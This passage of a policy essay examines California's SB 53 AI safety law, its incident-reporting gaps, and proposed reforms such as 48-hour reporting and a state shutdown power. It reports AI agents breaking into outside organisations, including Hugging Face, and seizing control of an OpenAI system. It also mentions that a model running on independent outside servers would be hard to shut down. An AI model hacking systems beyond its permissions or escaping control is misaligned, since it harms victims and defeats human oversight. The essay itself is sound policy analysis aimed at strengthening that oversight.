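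The statute also directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training a model, and that outsiders can verify. These preferences are reasonable, but they favour training compute over measures of capability. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the experts who advised Newsom in 2025 thought decisions about which models to regulate should also depend on evaluations of risk and a model's "downstream footprint", meaning its effects once people use it.

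An earlier draft, which the California Assembly (2025) analysed that July, would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. This would probably have been quicker than amending the law, but it would also have let the official who enforces the law decide whom it covers, which may explain some of the legislature's reluctance.

The Office of Emergency Services must also produce its first yearly summary of incidents by January 2027. Because so few events are reportable, the summary might contain few incidents or none, even in a year when AI agents broke into several outside organisations. Legislators could mistake a low number for good news, so the office should explain prominently what the number leaves out.

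If the department recommends a change in January 2027 and legislators pass it that year, it will by default take effect in January 2028, up to two years after the evidence for it appeared. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect when the governor signs it, but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. The yearly review doesn't require legislators to use either one.

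### Have records changed the rules?

Records of the July 2026 breach have visibly affected policy. On 21 August, about a month after disclosing its agents' role in the breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web reports that OpenAI was the first major AI company to request changes to the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

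Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Diario TI more cautiously describes a change of emphasis, because the company's letter to Newsom that August did not name the bill. Either way, OpenAI was now asking for rules about unreleased models, and it had learned from its own records that these models could do harm.

The request would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not clearly cover the warning signs in June, when agents gained control of one of OpenAI's own systems. The state also learns nothing from a duty to monitor unless the developer has to report what it finds. On 9 September, Lehane went further and said developers should promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems or confidential information their models materially access, alter or destroy without permission. Prompt notice would help victims, who may need to save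 logs. He also supported federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI was still working out which ones.

Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for them. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. But most of SB 53's heavier duties apply only to large developers, and Lehane wants federal rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced laboratories, which weakens the objection. Legislators can keep that limit and judge the proposal on its merits, since, as Kimura accepts, it could both benefit OpenAI and be necessary.

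On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says he asked how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable and how to require shutdown mechanisms, a requirement in the bill he vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener wrote both that bill and the narrower SB 53, and he thinks choosing the narrower law was a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

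Newsom released the agencies' recommendations on 18 November. The table compares the main ones with existing law. Its descriptions of the recommendations come from Wiblin and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

| | SB 53 | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Each large developer writes its own framework | The state sets minimum standards |
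| Loss of control without injury | Usually not reportable | Reportable |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Independent evaluation | Large developers describe any they use | Continuous, with unredacted findings for the state |
| Computing used to automate AI research | No specific duty to report | Quarterly reports and a possible cap |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power to order one | The state can order one if a company fails to act |

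California's proposed shutdown power shows how a legislature might limit the harm from a mistaken response. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control to order a shutdown. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance, so each use of the power would produce another record.

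The power would also come too late for some models. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that the recommendations acknowledge that a model already on independent outside servers would be difficult to shut down.

Most of the records that prompted these proposals came from Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR, not from SB 53's reporting system. The law contributed mainly by not covering the breach, which showed legislators a gap they could fix. Records were probably not the only cause. CalMatters also notes public alarm, including the reaction to an Anthropic researcher who resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and that Newsom may run for president.

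The response has still been slow compared with the technology. If a new law takes effect in January 2028, it will come more than 17 months after the breach, long enough for a measure that doubles every four months to grow about 20-fold. The attorney general moved faster under existing law, suing OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks the same week Newsom released the recommendations. A lawsuit may compensate for harm and encourage more care, but it can't set rules for the next model.

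### Advice on implementation and federal bills

The Carnegie report on SB 53, published eight days before Newsom's announcement, is mainly about making the existing law work. Ziosi and the other contributors write that California still has to decide which companies to include, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents, among other things. They expect these early decisions to shape how the state manages risk for years. They also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The July breach suggests that it does not.

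These details matter because a new law will rely on the same offices. If the Office of Emergency Services can't sort incident reports that arrive within 15 days, it won't do better with more reports arriving within 48 hours.

Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan federal proposals for independent audits, incident reports, evaluations before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems. None had become law by late November 2026. The Trump administration has largely preferred voluntary measures, so supporters may need enough votes to override a veto.

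Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, reports that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. If they all voted for a bill, they would still need 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, or 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin, who campaigns for stronger rules, thinks a strict AI law is unlikely to get that many votes, but he sees signs that mandatory incident reporting might. Congress could therefore end up where California started, with a duty to report but little power to act on the reports.

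### Reports that officials cannot read or act on

The AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services may already collect more information than they can use. Wiblin wants the state to fund the agencies that would set standards, license evaluators and act on what the evaluators find, and he warns that hiring will take time.

Fixed triggers reduce the expertise that officials need. An official needs expert knowledge to decide whether a model is dangerous, but much less to see that a score has passed a limit experts set earlier. Standard forms also help, because software can compare each quarter's answers with the previous quarter's and pick out the changes.

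The agency also needs a way to decide which reports to read first. Reports that an agent is still active or a person is in danger could go to an expert within the hour, and reports of a new ability or an unfamiliar kind of failure could go to a specialist within a week. The agency could count the rest and read a random sample. Software that looks for alarming words would miss a serious event if the developer described it in dull language, but a person reading the sample might notice it.

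Sorting reports better would not give officials more power to act on them. Suppose a large developer in California follows its own framework, which has weak safeguards, and truthfully reports that its unreleased model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Diario TI reports that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but this developer may not have violated anything, so officials could understand the report and still have no authority to make the company stop.

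Regulators could use the report to ask the company to wait, warn other agencies, or show legislators why the law needs to change. That makes it better than no report, but the company could go on using the model while the legislature debated. The November recommendations would deal with this by giving the state its own minimum standards. They would also put the burden of proof on developers, according to Wiblin, and let a court make proof of compliance a condition of further development.

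New powers will not help if nobody knows how to use them. The Office of Emergency Services regularly practises for earthquakes and fires, and could do the same for AI. It could send itself a mock incident report on a Friday evening and time how long the report takes to reach someone who understands it, how long that person takes to contact the developer, and how long a senior official takes to decide what to do.
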